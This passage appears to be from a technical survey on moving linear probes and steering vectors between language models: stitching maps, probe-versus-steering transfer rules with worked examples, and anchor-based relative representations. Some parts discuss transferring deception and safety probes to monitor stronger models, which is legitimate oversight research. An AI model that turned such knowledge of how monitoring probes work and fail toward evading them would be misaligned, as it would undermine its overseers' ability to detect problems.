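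Part of the reason may be the fitting method. Structural features are active more often, so they account for more of the variance, and preserving them does more to reduce the squared error that the map is fitted to minimize. Chen and colleagues also suggest that larger models may use their extra dimensions mostly for more specific meanings. Either explanation would make safety probes harder to transfer, since concepts such as deception are semantic and rare in web text. Fitting the map on texts where the concept is common should help if the first explanation is right, but may not if the second is, because the smaller model would lack the feature.

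The classification is rough. For example, a feature that responds only to the word "But" counts as structural because the rewriting leaves that word in place. A high correlation also does not prove that a feature causes the same behaviour in both models. Chen and colleagues examined a few features more closely. One feature in GPT-2 small largely switches off an attention head, a component that moves information between tokens, by making it put more weight on the first token of the text. After transfer to GPT-2 medium, the feature had the same effect on one head but the opposite effect on another.

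### Matching activations or minimizing the task loss

Chen and colleagues trained their stitches to reproduce activations. Lenc and Vedaldi, Bansal and colleagues, and most later work in vision instead trained the stitch so that the hybrid would give correct answers. *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (Balogh and Jelasity, 2024) calls these approaches *direct matching* and *task loss matching*, and shows that the second can be badly misleading.

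The simplest test was to stitch layers of a network to other layers of the same network. Any sensible measure should rate a layer as most similar to itself. Direct matching passed every time, while task loss matching passed in 64% of cases for one image classifier, ResNet-18, and 24% for another, a small vision transformer. In one ResNet, a stitch from the last block back to the first kept essentially all of the accuracy, though these blocks do very different things.

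Balogh and Jelasity traced the problem to the activations that such stitches produce. They trained a detector to distinguish a layer's normal activations from unusual ones. For many task-trained stitches, the detector separated the stitched activations from normal ones almost perfectly, even though the hybrid classified images well. These stitches had learned to produce unnatural inputs that happened to make the upper layers give the right answer. With direct matching, the stitched activations looked normal whenever the hybrid worked well.

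Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, stitched together representations with no relevant information in common. One network classified plain patches of colour, and the other classified greyscale handwritten digits. Using only colour patches, they trained a stitch to map each colour to a digit class. The hybrid was 100% accurate at every layer they tried, compared with 99% for the digit network on digits. They also replaced the lower layers of an ImageNet classifier with random noise, grouped into one cluster per class. From the fourth block on, the hybrid assigned every cluster to its class, while the intact classifier was right on 76% of real images.

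Smith and colleagues favour the explanation that a stitch can succeed whenever the lower network separates the classes into clusters, whatever features distinguish them. The stitch only has to send each cluster to a region that the upper network assigns to the right class. When they made the noise clusters overlap more, accuracy fell. They also stitched a digit classifier to itself so that it classified a 0 as a 1, a 1 as a 2, and so on, which worked well in the later layers. These results cast doubt on the claim by Bansal and colleagues that a better hybrid indicates a better representation. In the coloured-digit experiments, stitching a colour-based network into a shape-based one raised accuracy, but at some layers so did the reverse.

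Labels used to train the stitch could create the concept that a transferred probe is supposed to find. Matching activations on unlabelled text avoids this, but it does not guarantee that the two models use the same information. Suppose that false statements in the fitting texts are nearly always informal, and that the source encodes formality but not truth. Least squares will then map informality to the target's average activation for false statements. New texts from the same collection will not reveal the error, so the map needs testing on texts where formality does not predict truth.

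Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2025), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, propose a stricter test for image classifiers. For each real image, they start from random noise and adjust the pixels until the lower network's activation nearly matches the one for the real image. They then fit the stitch on these artificial images and test it on real ones. If the upper network responds to details that don't affect the lower network's activation, its own activations differ between the artificial and real images, and the stitch learns the wrong targets. The test separated networks that relied on different cues but had looked alike under ordinary stitching.

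Direct matching treats errors of the same size alike, whether or not the later layers use the directions in which they occur. Lenc and Vedaldi had already seen this problem in a related experiment that fitted maps to undo the effect of flipping an image. In deeper layers, the maps that reproduced activations best gave worse classifications than maps trained on the task. Athanasiadis and colleagues suggest a compromise that matches activations at the stitch and at every later layer up to the second-last. For language models, both this and task loss matching require computing gradients through the upper layers, which Chen and colleagues avoided because they considered the extra computation unnecessary.

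### Affine and nonlinear maps

The usual argument for an affine map is that it is too simple to compute a concept the source lacks. A large enough nonlinear stitch could compute the concept from raw information in the lower layers, so its success would show little about either model. Smith and colleagues show experimentally that even a linear stitch has more freedom than this argument implies, at least when it is trained on labels. An affine map also keeps a linear probe linear after transfer.

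A nonlinear map might still be more accurate, but there is little direct evidence. In *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps*, Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026) tried a general two-layer network that took in the activations of all layers at once. It did much worse than the more structured versions of their method. They had only about 1,000 training prompts, so the cause may be a shortage of data more than a fault in nonlinear maps. Their best method adds a small nonlinear correction to a linear map.

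### Different tokenizers and the choice of text

Token-by-token pairing requires both models to split the text in the same way. If one tokenizer keeps "unbelievable" whole and the other splits it into three pieces, the pieces have no obvious counterparts. Chen and colleagues avoided this problem by pairing only models from the same family. Sudakov and colleagues instead used only the activation at the last token of each prompt, where both models have processed the entire prompt. This works for any two tokenizers, but it gives one pair per prompt instead of hundreds. Sudakov and colleagues had about 1,000 pairs per layer to fit their maps, whereas Chen and colleagues had tens of millions. A compromise would be to pair only tokens that end at the same character.

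The text used to fit the map should also resemble what the model will process in use. Chen and colleagues fitted their main stitches on web text, which lacks the special tokens that mark turns in a chat. When they transferred instruction-following steering vectors between chat models, the results were much weaker than for vectors that control the response language. They had computed the instruction vectors at the last token of a prompt, and they suspect that the stitch had never learned to map the chat tokens, though they also had very few examples for some instructions.

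### Choosing which layers to connect

A common rule is to pair layers at the same relative depth, such as layer 8 of a 16-layer model with layer 14 of a 28-layer model. Chen and colleagues instead chose a layer in the smaller model and used SVCCA to find the most similar layer in the larger one. SVCCA reduces each set of activations to its main directions, then measures how strongly the two sets correlate after the best linear transformation of each. For GPT-2, this matched layer 6 of 12 with layer 10 of 24, slightly earlier than layer 12, which the rule would give.

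A layer in one model often has no clear best match in the other. Balogh and Jelasity trained 12-block vision transformers from different starting weights and checked which block in one network gave the smallest matching error for each block in another. The best match was the block at the same depth in only 25% of cases, compared with 8% by chance. This is less surprising in a transformer than in other architectures, because each layer only adds an update to the residual stream, so neighbouring layers have similar activations.

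Sudakov and colleagues dropped the assumption that each layer has one partner. Their method, MATCHA, predicts every layer of model B from a weighted average of all the layers of model A. It computes the weights separately for each prompt, using the attention mechanism familiar from transformers:

weights = softmax(Q Kᵀ / √d).

Q has one learned row for each layer of B. K has one row for each layer of A, computed from A's activations on the prompt, and d is the length of each row. The softmax ensures that the weights for each layer of B are positive and sum to 1. The weighted averages then pass through one matrix shared by all layers, followed by the nonlinear correction.

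They tested MATCHA on all 42 ordered pairs of seven chat models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They measured recall, which is how often the mapped activation for a prompt was closer to model B's true activation on that prompt than to its activations on the other test prompts. They also trained a probe on model B to detect wrong answers to trivia questions and applied it to model A's mapped activations. The table gives averages over the pairs whose models differ in depth.

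| Method | Recall, A shallower | Recall, A deeper | Probe AUROC, A shallower | Probe AUROC, A deeper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same relative depth, separate linear regressions | 0.627 | 0.617 | 0.601 | 0.605 |
| Same relative depth, MATCHA's shared map | 0.686 | 0.757 | 0.664 | 0.654 |
| MATCHA | 0.808 | 0.847 | 0.693 | 0.658 |

The last two rows differ only in how they combine layers, so they are the fair comparison for the layer weights. Using many layers clearly improved recall, especially for models from different families. It had much less effect on what model B would predict from the mapped activations. When A was the shallower model, a measure of overlap in next-token predictions rose only from 0.435 to 0.449. The poor result for separate regressions is only weak evidence against linear maps, because each regression had only about 1,000 prompts and every model's activations have more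 than 1,000 dimensions. The shared map learns from all layers together, so it has many more examples per coefficient.

The learned weights mostly followed relative depth, but each layer of B drew on a band of neighbouring layers in A. Weights that depended on the prompt did better than fixed weights. Because MATCHA mixes layers with prompt-dependent weights, a probe carried through it is no longer a single direction in one layer of the new model. A monitor therefore has to record every layer and run the map for each prompt, although the map takes only about 0.06 milliseconds.

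For probes, MATCHA's gain over the one-layer version is smallest when moving from a shallower model to a deeper one, the direction that matters most for supervising stronger models. The last column shows this case, since the probe belongs to model B. MATCHA scored 0.658 there and the one-layer version 0.654, a difference within the variation between training runs. Depth is also an imperfect proxy for ability here, since Qwen2.5-3B, with 36 layers, counts as deeper than Llama-3.1-8B, with 32.

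## Moving a probe and moving a steering vector are different operations

Probes and steering vectors each need their own rule for passing through a fitted map, because neither is an activation. A steering vector is a change in an activation, so it goes through the map's matrix without the offset. A probe assigns a score to an activation, so it goes through the transpose of the reverse map, which runs from the stronger model to the weaker one. Using the wrong rule can turn a good probe into one that does little better than guessing.

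### The two transfer rules

Let M and p be the matrix and offset of the map from source to target, and let N and q be those of the map from target to source. For the same text,

h_T ≈ M h_S + p,

h_S ≈ N h_T + q.

Adding a steering vector v to the source activation changes the mapped activation by

[M(h_S + v) + p] − [M h_S + p] = M v.

The offset cancels, so the target's steering vector is M v.

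The target's probe should give the target activation the same score that w gives the source activation. Substituting the reverse map into the score gives

w·h_S ≈ w·(N h_T + q) = (Nᵀw)·h_T + w·q.

The target's probe is therefore Nᵀw. The constant w·q shifts every score equally, so it does not affect AUROC, but a monitor with a fixed threshold must include it. Chen and colleagues used both rules with their up and down maps. Lee and Kondor derive the probe rule more abstractly. They treat a concept as a linear function on a space that both models share, and apply it to each model by first mapping that model's activations into the space.

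The same thing happens with a change of units. A steering vector changes like a length, and a probe changes like a price per unit of length. When a shop switches from metres to centimetres, a length of 2 becomes 200 and a price of 300 pence per metre becomes 3 pence per centimetre, so the total cost stays at 600 pence.

If N is the exact inverse of M, the two rules together preserve the effect of the steering vector on the probe's score:

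(Nᵀw)·(M v) = w·(N M v) = w·v.

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) uses the same identity to build a similarity measure that does not depend on either model's coordinate system.

Maps fitted in opposite directions between two models are only approximate inverses of each other. M has no inverse if the models differ in width, and noise shrinks the maps even if the widths match. Suppose each model has one coordinate, scaled to variance 1, and the two coordinates have a correlation of 0.7. Least squares gives a slope of 0.7 in each direction, so a round trip multiplies a vector by 0.49. With many coordinates, some directions shrink more than others, so a transferred vector can also end up pointing in the wrong direction.

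### A worked example

Suppose model B's activations are model A's with the first coordinate doubled and the second halved, so (x, y) becomes (2x, y/2). The steering vector (1, 1) then becomes (2, 0.5). The reverse map halves the first coordinate and doubles the second, and its matrix is symmetric, so transposing it changes nothing and the probe (1, 1) becomes (0.5, 2). The last column of the table shows the result of applying the steering rule to the probe instead.

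| Text | Activation in A | Score of (1, 1) in A | Activation in B | Score of (0.5, 2) in B | Score of (2, 0.5) in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive 1 | (3, −1) | 2 | (6, −0.5) | 2 | 11.75 |
| Positive 2 | (−1, 3) | 2 | (−2, 1.5) | 2 | −3.25 |
| Negative 1 | (1, −3) | −2 | (2, −1.5) | −2 | 3.25 |
| Negative 2 | (−3, 1) | −2 | (−6, 0.5) | −2 | −11.75 |

The probe rule reproduces every score. The steering rule doubles a weight on a coordinate that B has already doubled, so the score becomes 4x + y/4 instead of x + y. The second positive text then scores below the first negative one, and the AUROC falls from 1 to 0.75.

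The opposite mistake, moving a steering vector as if it were a probe, distorts the steering. Adding (2, 0.5) in B corresponds to the intended addition of (1, 1) in A. Adding (0.5, 2) corresponds to adding (0.25, 4), which moves the first coordinate a quarter as far as intended and the second four times as far. This wrong vector also raises the probe's score by 4.25, compared with 2 for the correct one, so anyone who judged steering by that score would prefer the wrong vector.

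The two rules agree if the map is a rotation. The inverse of a rotation is its transpose, so N = Mᵀ and Nᵀ = M. This is why one rule was enough for the rotated reviews in the first section. If the map also scales all coordinates equally, the two results differ in length but still have the same direction. The rules give different directions only if the map stretches some directions more than others.

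Unequal stretching also changes the angle between a probe and a steering vector. In A both are (1, 1), so the angle is zero. In B they are (0.5, 2) and (2, 0.5), which are 62 degrees apart, although each does what it did in A. The angle between the two directions can therefore differ between models even when the probe detects the same concept and the steering vector changes it in the same way.

### Adding the offset to a steering vector

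Bello and colleagues write the transferred steering vector as M v + p, where p is the offset, but the derivation above shows that the offset should cancel. Suppose the map in the worked example also had an offset of (0, 3). The vector (1, 1) would become (2, 3.5), and its opposite (−1, −1) would become (−2, 2.5). The mapped vectors would no longer be opposites, and both would raise the second coordinate. Even the zero vector would become a push of (0, 3).

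A least-squares offset comes from the mean activations on the fitting texts, so it does not depend on the concept. If it is much longer than M v, the steering vectors for different concepts will all point in nearly the same direction. Scaling the result to length 1, as is common, does not remove the error. Bello and colleagues do not compare steering with and without the offset, so it is unclear how much the offset affected their results. Steering with the offset alone would be a simple check.

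### Detecting a concept and changing it

The best probe and the best steering vector often differ even within one model. Suppose that true statements average 1 higher than false ones on the first coordinate and the same on the second. The mean difference is (1, 0). Suppose also that formality, which is unrelated to truth, moves both coordinates together, so that within each class each has variance 1 and their covariance is 0.8. A standard probe for this situation is the Fisher discriminant,

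w = Σ⁻¹ Δμ,

where Σ is the covariance matrix within the classes and Δμ is the mean difference. Here w is proportional to (1, −0.8). It subtracts the second coordinate to remove the effect of formality from the first. If the activations are normally distributed, this raises the AUROC from 0.76 for the mean difference to 0.88. As a steering vector, however, (1, −0.8) also lowers the second coordinate, which does not differ between true and false statements.

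These two directions automatically follow the two transfer rules. If M is invertible, the mean difference in the target is M Δμ and the covariance is M Σ Mᵀ. The target's discriminant is then

(M Σ Mᵀ)⁻¹ M Δμ = (M⁻¹)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ Δμ = Nᵀw.

Many steering methods add a probe directly to an activation. Park, Nief and colleagues (2026), in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, call this a "type mismatch", because a probe is a function of activations and belongs to a different space. They propose *dual steering* for last-layer activations, which directly determine the next-token probabilities. Dual steering takes the average of the tokens' output vectors, weighted by those probabilities, adds the probe to it, and then finds the activation that produces the new average. Park and colleagues prove that this reaches a given probe score with the smallest change in the next-token distribution, measured by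 KL divergence. When they steered a Gemma model towards third-person verbs in one test, adding the probe directly raised the probability of the unrelated word "to", while dual steering shifted probability from "maintain" to "maintains".

Other recent work finds the same separation in middle layers, though its size depends on the concept. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026), the angle between the detecting and controlling directions was near 0 degrees for output format and about 83 degrees for hallucination. In *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (2026), the detecting and controlling directions for human values were almost perpendicular, with cosines of 0.01 to 0.09. *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors* (2026) describes vectors that detect a concept well but consistently push behaviour the opposite way. But good detection and good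 steering are partly compatible. When *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) restricted probes to the directions with the most influence on later layers, steering improved substantially and median detection accuracy fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%.

Trained probes sometimes steer better than mean differences. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, compared the two in Llama-3.1-8B. For deception and high-stakes situations, logistic regression was better at detection and the mean difference was better at steering. For sycophancy, the mean difference was better at detection and logistic regression was better at steering, a reversal they attribute partly to the data. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) studied which of two conflicting instructions a model follows. The mean difference separated the classes best but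 reached a steering score of 0.156, compared with 0.530 for an average of four logistic-regression probes.

### The best direction for each role within a model

Most of these comparisons use only two or three fixed directions. Sadeghi and Becker instead tested a continuous family between the discriminant and the mean difference,

w_λ ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Δμ,

with each direction scaled to length 1. A small λ makes full use of the covariance, while a very large λ gives the mean difference. They measured λ in units of τ, the average within-class variance per coordinate, because activations differ so much in scale between models. A positive λ is also necessary in practice, since they had fewer labelled examples than coordinates and Σ therefore had no inverse.

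The models were Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B, all instruction-tuned. For truthfulness, the probe had to separate true from false answers in TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The steering effect was the change in the log-likelihood gap between the true answer and the best false one. For sentiment, the probe had to separate positive from negative Yelp reviews, and the steering effect was the change in the odds of positive over negative words after the phrase "Overall, the experience was".

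Stronger steering usually has a larger effect on the concept, but it also disturbs the model's other behavior. Sadeghi and Becker therefore compared all directions at the same *side effect*, which they defined as the average KL divergence between the model's next-token predictions with and without steering on 200 neutral Wikipedia sentences. Without this control, a direction could look better just because it changed the model's predictions more.

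In all six combinations of model and concept, the best probe was closer to the discriminant than the best steering vector. Probes worked best near λ = τ, where their AUROC was 0.96–0.98, compared with 0.60–0.89 at the mean difference. Steering was strongest with λ between 10τ and 316τ. Repeating the test at ten depths gave the same order in 59 of 60 combinations of model, concept and depth. The exception was an early Llama layer where the mean difference did not steer truthfulness at all. Gemma's mean difference steered both truthfulness and sentiment even though it was nearly useless as a probe, with AUROCs of 0.60 and 0.63 respectively.

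How well a probe steers compared with the mean difference depends on the concept and the texts. For truthfulness, the direction at λ = τ had only 21–64% of the mean difference's effect. For sentiment, the best probe steered about as well as the mean difference, and an intermediate direction did 27–56% better. Part of the reason was that the probe used up to 120 words of a review, while the steering prompt contained only the first 24 words and the closing phrase. When the probe also used the steering prompt, the sentiment direction at λ = τ had only 22–54% of the mean difference's effect, and the intermediate direction's advantage disappeared in Llama and Gemma and shrank in Qwen.

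### Probes and mean differences across models

Sadeghi and Becker then moved directions for two concepts between every ordered pair of the three models, which gave twelve cases. They fitted a separate ridge-regression map for each ordered pair on 12,800 neutral Wikipedia texts. They measured how much of the target probe's AUROC above 0.5 the transferred probe kept, and how much of the target mean difference's steering effect the transferred mean difference kept. They also tried each direction with the wrong rule. All values are percentages of the performance of the target's own direction.

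| Concept and pair | Probe, probe rule | Probe, steering rule | Mean difference, steering rule | Mean difference, probe rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness, Llama to Qwen | 81 | 62 | 64 | 61 |
| Truthfulness, Llama to Gemma | 89 | 10 | 44 | 30 |
| Truthfulness, Qwen to Llama | 83 | 74 | 54 | 39 |
| Truthfulness, Qwen to Gemma | 88 | 10 | 53 | 21 |
| Truthfulness, Gemma to Llama | 91 | 83 | 62 | −13 |
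| Truthfulness, Gemma to Qwen | 89 | 87 | 69 | −3 |
| Sentiment, Llama to Qwen | 89 | 84 | 93 | 85 |
| Sentiment, Llama to Gemma | 86 | −10 | 72 | 32 |
| Sentiment, Qwen to Llama | 91 | 86 | 65 | 45 |
| Sentiment, Qwen to Gemma | 91 | 17 | 70 | 28 |
| Sentiment, Gemma to Llama | 91 | 86 | 70 | 5 |
| Sentiment, Gemma to Qwen | 91 | 85 | 81 | 7 |

With the correct rules, probes kept 81–91% of their performance and mean differences kept 44–93%. The mean difference kept less than the probe in 11 of the 12 cases, all but sentiment from Llama to Qwen. Each kind of direction did better with its own rule in every case.

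The wrong rule did the most damage when Gemma was involved, probably because maps into Gemma stretch some directions far more than others. As in the worked example, a probe moved forward through such a map puts large weights on the stretched directions, whether or not they carry the concept. Sadeghi and Becker also moved probes with an orthogonal map (a rotation, possibly with a reflection), for which the two rules give the same result. The orthogonal map did about as well as the probe rule in ten cases and worse only when moving sentiment probes into Gemma. They did not test it for steering.

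A transferred mean difference can also steer the target model without resembling the target's own mean difference. The sentiment vectors from Llama and Qwen had cosines of −0.02 and −0.17 (not necessarily in that order) with Gemma's mean difference, yet kept 72% and 70% of its effect. Most of the length of Gemma's mean difference lies along directions that do not carry the concept, so a vector can have a low cosine with it and still point toward the concept.

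### How strong the comparison is

Sadeghi and Becker decided in advance to count 80% or more as strong sharing and less than 50% as weak sharing. By these criteria, nine of the twelve cases are inconclusive, mostly because the steering figure falls between the two thresholds. In one case the models share the probe but not the steering vector, and in two they share both. Each model appears in eight of the twelve cases, so "11 of 12" is much weaker evidence than it would be from twelve independent tests.

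AUROC also makes the probes look more robust than they are, because it is near its maximum. For normally distributed scores, an AUROC of 0.97 means the class averages are 2.66 standard deviations apart. If the transferred probe loses a third of that distance, its AUROC is still about 0.90, which is 84% of the original's performance above chance. When Sadeghi and Becker compared the distances, they found that the probes kept 65–79% of the original separation. That percentage was still higher than the steering figure in nine of the twelve cases, including all six for truthfulness.

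Errors in the maps may also cause part of the loss in steering. The maps' R², the share of variance they explain, was 0.48–0.70 on new neutral texts but 0.13–0.47 on the texts about truthfulness and sentiment. The probes went through maps of the same quality, but steering may be more sensitive to errors. If the map adds an irrelevant component to a steering vector, that component can cause side effects that count toward the permitted limit. The same component may have little effect on a probe if activations hardly vary in that direction.

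The choice of steering vector matters too. Sadeghi and Becker transferred the source's direction at λ = 10τ. For sentiment, it steered better than the transferred mean difference in all six pairs, with 79–120% of the effect of the target's own mean difference. For truthfulness, it steered better in only two. All these transfers used different texts for probing and steering, which had inflated the advantage of intermediate directions for sentiment within a model. The lower steering figures apply to the mean difference, and a better vector might transfer more of the effect.

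### The "unknown" concept

Truthfulness and sentiment are properties of a text, so their labels are the same for every model. Sadeghi and Becker also tested a concept whose labels depend on the model. Each model answered 4,000 factual questions six times, giving one main answer and five sampled answers, and was allowed to say "I don't know". The researchers labelled a question "unknown" for a model if none of its six answers was correct. They measured steering by the rise in "I don't know" answers among uncertain errors, which were unknown questions where the model's main answer was wrong and at most two of the five sampled answers repeated it.

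Probes again transferred better than mean differences, keeping 89–96% of the target probe's performance above chance, while the mean differences kept 30–79% of their steering effect. The target probes had AUROCs of 0.92–0.95, further below the maximum than for the other concepts, and probes kept more than mean differences in all six pairs, whichever way Sadeghi and Becker measured probe performance. The steering result is also easier to interpret because it is measured in changed answers instead of changes in likelihood. The models' own mean differences raised abstention on uncertain errors by 44 percentage points in Llama, 30 in Qwen and 18 in Gemma, and the transferred ones raised it by 7–24. Within a model, however, the roles of probe and steering vector were harder to separate, since steering with the best probe had 73–100% of the mean difference's effect.

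The probe's success does not show that it detects what the target model has learned. The model had already abstained on between 68% and 92% of the "unknown" questions, so the probe mostly predicts whether the model will answer "I don't know". Agreement between the models on which questions had a correct answer was also only moderate (Cohen's κ of 0.56–0.65, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). A probe that detected obscure questions in general could transfer well under these conditions, even if it missed the facts that one model has learned and the other has not.

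## Describing activations by their distance to shared examples

Every new pair of models needs its own learned map. The anchor method avoids this fitting step by replacing each activation with a list of its similarities to the activations of fixed reference texts, called anchors. The list has one entry per anchor, so its length is the same in every model, and a probe trained on one model's lists can run on another's. But the method assumes more about how the two models are related than a learned map does.

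### Relative representations

The idea comes from Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues (2022), in *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication*. They trained the same small network several times from different starting weights and found that the activations came out rotated or rescaled, while the angles between them stayed nearly the same. They therefore describe a text x by its *relative representation* to anchors a₁ to a_k,

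r(x) = [ sim(h(x), h(a₁)), …, sim(h(x), h(a_k)) ],

where sim is the cosine similarity, the dot product of two vectors divided by both their lengths. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones.

In one test, Moschella and colleagues used FastText and Word2Vec, two sets of English word vectors trained on different data. The sets share about 20,000 words, and 300 random ones served as anchors. Before the conversion, a word's two vectors had an average cosine of 0.01. Afterwards the average was 0.86, and a word's closest match in the other set was usually the word itself. But when they compared each word's ten nearest neighbours in the two sets, only 34–39% of the distinct neighbours appeared in both.

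The two models can use different inputs as anchors, as long as each anchor for one model corresponds to an anchor for the other. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) lists transfer between languages as one use of the method, with matching texts in the two languages as anchors.

### What angles preserve

The four texts from the previous section's worked example show how the method works and how it fails. Two anchors have activations (1, 1) and (1, −1) in model A. We record the angle from each text to each anchor in A and in two altered copies of A. The first copy rotates every activation by 90 degrees and triples its length. The second copy doubles every activation's first coordinate and halves its second coordinate.

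| Text | Activation in A | Angles to the two anchors in A | Angles in the rotated copy | Angles in the stretched copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive 1 | (3, −1) | 63°, 27° | 63°, 27° | 19°, 9° |
| Positive 2 | (−1, 3) | 63°, 153° | 63°, 153° | 129°, 157° |
| Negative 1 | (1, −3) | 117°, 27° | 117°, 27° | 51°, 23° |
| Negative 2 | (−3, 1) | 117°, 153° | 117°, 153° | 161°, 171° |

A probe trained on A's angles learns that positive texts lie within 90 degrees of the first anchor. It works perfectly in the rotated copy, which has the same angles. In the stretched copy, the second positive text is much further from the first anchor than the first negative text is, and the AUROC falls to 0.75.

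That is the same AUROC the probe had in the previous section when it was mapped with the steering rule, and the cause is the same. An anchor's activation passes through the forward map like any other activation, so a score based on closeness to the anchor follows the steering rule instead of the probe rule. Stretching can change angles a great deal. For example, the vectors (1, 0) and (1, 1) are 45 degrees apart, but the stretch turns them into (2, 0) and (2, 0.5), which are 14 degrees apart.

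Shifting every activation by the same vector also changes the angles between them. The vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) are perpendicular, but adding (10, 10) to both leaves them about 5 degrees apart. Moschella and colleagues acknowledge this and rely on the normalization steps inside networks to keep activations centred.

An affine relation between two models is therefore not enough for anchors to work exactly. The extra assumption they need makes up for a lack of data. Anchors are paired activations, the same kind of data used to fit a learned map, but 300 pairs are far too few to determine an affine map between models with a width of 4,096.

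### Correcting for unequal stretching

Svendsen, Jakobsen and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Relative Representations with Learned Anchors and Whitened Inner Products*, replace the cosine with a similarity that does survive stretching and shifts:

s(x, a) = (h(x) − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h(a) − μ),

where μ is the model's mean activation and Σ its covariance matrix. Suppose a second model's activations are M h + p, with M invertible. Its mean is then Mμ + p and its covariance is M Σ Mᵀ. The offset cancels in both differences, and the middle of the formula becomes Mᵀ (M Σ Mᵀ)⁻¹ M, which equals Σ⁻¹. The similarity is therefore the same in both models. Each anchor now acts as a probe with weights Σ⁻¹(h(a) − μ). This has the form of the Fisher discriminant, so it follows the probe rule.

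Estimating Σ well enough for the correction takes many more texts than a few hundred anchors. Svendsen and colleagues stabilize the estimate by pulling it towards equal variance in all directions, which makes the invariance approximate. With random anchors, the new similarity often did worse than the cosine, so they also learn the anchors. Each learned anchor is a weighted average of many texts, with the same weights in every model. Performance levelled off at about 5 to 15 texts per dimension. At that ratio, a model with a width of 4,096 would need roughly 20,000 to 60,000 texts, and the method would lose much of the advantage of needing few texts.

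They tested the combination on four small language models from the GPT-2, TinyLlama and Gemma families, using relative representations to match sentences generated from templates across models. With random anchors and the cosine, they found the right sentence at most 10% of the time, compared with 82–96% with the new method. The gap was smaller when they classified the sentiment of product reviews in five languages, each with its own model. Classifiers moved to another language's model had F1 scores (a measure of classification accuracy) of 67–81 with the old method and 86–92 with the best version of the new one. Picking out one sentence among many built from the same templates is much harder than separating two classes, so a probe may transfer even where the angles match only roughly.

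### Probes built on angles across the whole network

Bakker and Louizos tested whether probes for a language model's own behaviour transfer this way. They used plain angles, without centring or whitening:

s(u, v) = arccos( u·v / (|u| |v|) ).

Their main change was to join the activations of all layers into one long vector before measuring the angle. For Llama-3.1-8B, that vector has 32 × 4,096 = 131,072 numbers. Replacing it with its angles to the anchors leaves 300 or 600. Joining the layers avoids having to match each layer of one model to a layer of another. However, the layers with the longest activations dominate, because the cosine between two joined vectors is a weighted sum of the cosines at the individual layers, with weights proportional to the product of the two activations' lengths. Single-layer probes, with the layer chosen on validation data from the source models, were not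 consistently better or worse than probes on the joined layers.

There were three groups of tasks:

- **Trivia.** The models answered multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA, SciQ (school science) and MMLU (general knowledge), with two or four options. Just before the answer, one probe predicted which option the model would choose and another predicted which was correct. There were 300 anchors.
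- **Safety.** The models replied to prompts from BeaverTails, a curated safety collection, and Toxic-chat, a set of real conversations. Llama Guard, a safety classifier, labelled each reply as safe or unsafe, and the probe predicted the label from angles averaged over the tokens of the reply. There were 600 anchors.
- **Mathematics.** The models solved problems from a collection called MATH. After 128 tokens of a solution, the probe predicted whether the final answer would be correct. There were 300 anchors.

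The first two groups used six models with 3 to 8 billion parameters from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. Several of these solved too few MATH problems to be useful, so the third group used a different set of four models with 4 to 12 billion parameters. Each model in turn was the target. The researchers trained a logistic-regression probe on a source model, then froze the probe and applied it to the target. The target only had to process the anchors once, without labels. The anchors came from the training questions or prompts of the same dataset, so they closely resembled the test texts.

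Bakker and Louizos choose among several source models without using labels from the target. They call this procedure *calibration*, although it sets no threshold. With five possible sources, they test each source's probe on labelled validation data from the other four and apply only the probe with the highest average AUROC to the target. The procedure needs labels for every source model.

### How much the probes kept

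The table gives AUROC as a percentage. For trivia, it covers the probes that predict the correct option.

| Task | Ordinary probe trained on the target | Anchored probe trained on the target | Transferred, average source | Transferred, calibrated source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, two options | 89.4 | 89.1 | 72.5 | 73.1 |
| TruthfulQA, four options | 85.5 | 84.1 | 73.5 | 76.9 |
| MMLU, two options | 94.8 | 96.2 | 95.9 | 96.2 |
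| MMLU, four options | 93.4 | 94.8 | 93.3 | 94.3 |
| SciQ, two options | 99.2 | 99.4 | 99.2 | 99.3 |
| SciQ, four options | 98.2 | 98.6 | 97.9 | 98.0 |
| BeaverTails | 96.5 | 94.9 | 81.1 | 86.4 |
| Toxic-chat | 88.6 | 87.5 | 81.6 | 83.6 |
| MATH | 77.9 | 81.8 | 75.2 | 78.0 |

Within a single model, replacing thousands of coordinates with a few hundred angles lowered probe performance only slightly, except on mathematics, where performance improved. The calibrated probes kept 85.0% of the anchored probes' AUROC above chance for safety, 88.1% for mathematics, 90.7% for the correct trivia option and 99.1% for the option the model would choose.

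Results varied widely around these averages. By the same measure, the probe for two-option TruthfulQA kept only 59%, while those for MMLU and SciQ kept nearly everything. The high figures may be weaker evidence that the probes detect truth than they seem. In the two-option versions, the models chose the correct answer 96% of the time on SciQ and 87% on MMLU, so a probe that detected only which letter the model was about to choose would do well. Such a probe would do much worse on TruthfulQA, where the models were right 69% of the time.

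The comparison with ordinary probes is clearer. On trivia, probes copied unchanged between Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B averaged 48.0, with individual results ranging from 19.6 to 69.5. On safety, they averaged 49.7. In a side experiment where each model judged whether its own reply was safe, copied probes scored 63.9 and anchored probes scored 84.3.

### Where the transfer failed

The clearest failure involved GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI outside the original pools. Transferred probes for mathematical correctness scored 52.4 on it, close to guessing. A probe trained on GPT-OSS's own angles scored 78.7, so the anchors did capture the information, but the rule learned on other models did not apply. Bakker and Louizos suggest the cause may be that GPT-OSS is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its parts, but they cannot separate this from other differences.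 Transfer to GPT-OSS did work on trivia, where probes for the correct option averaged 94.4.

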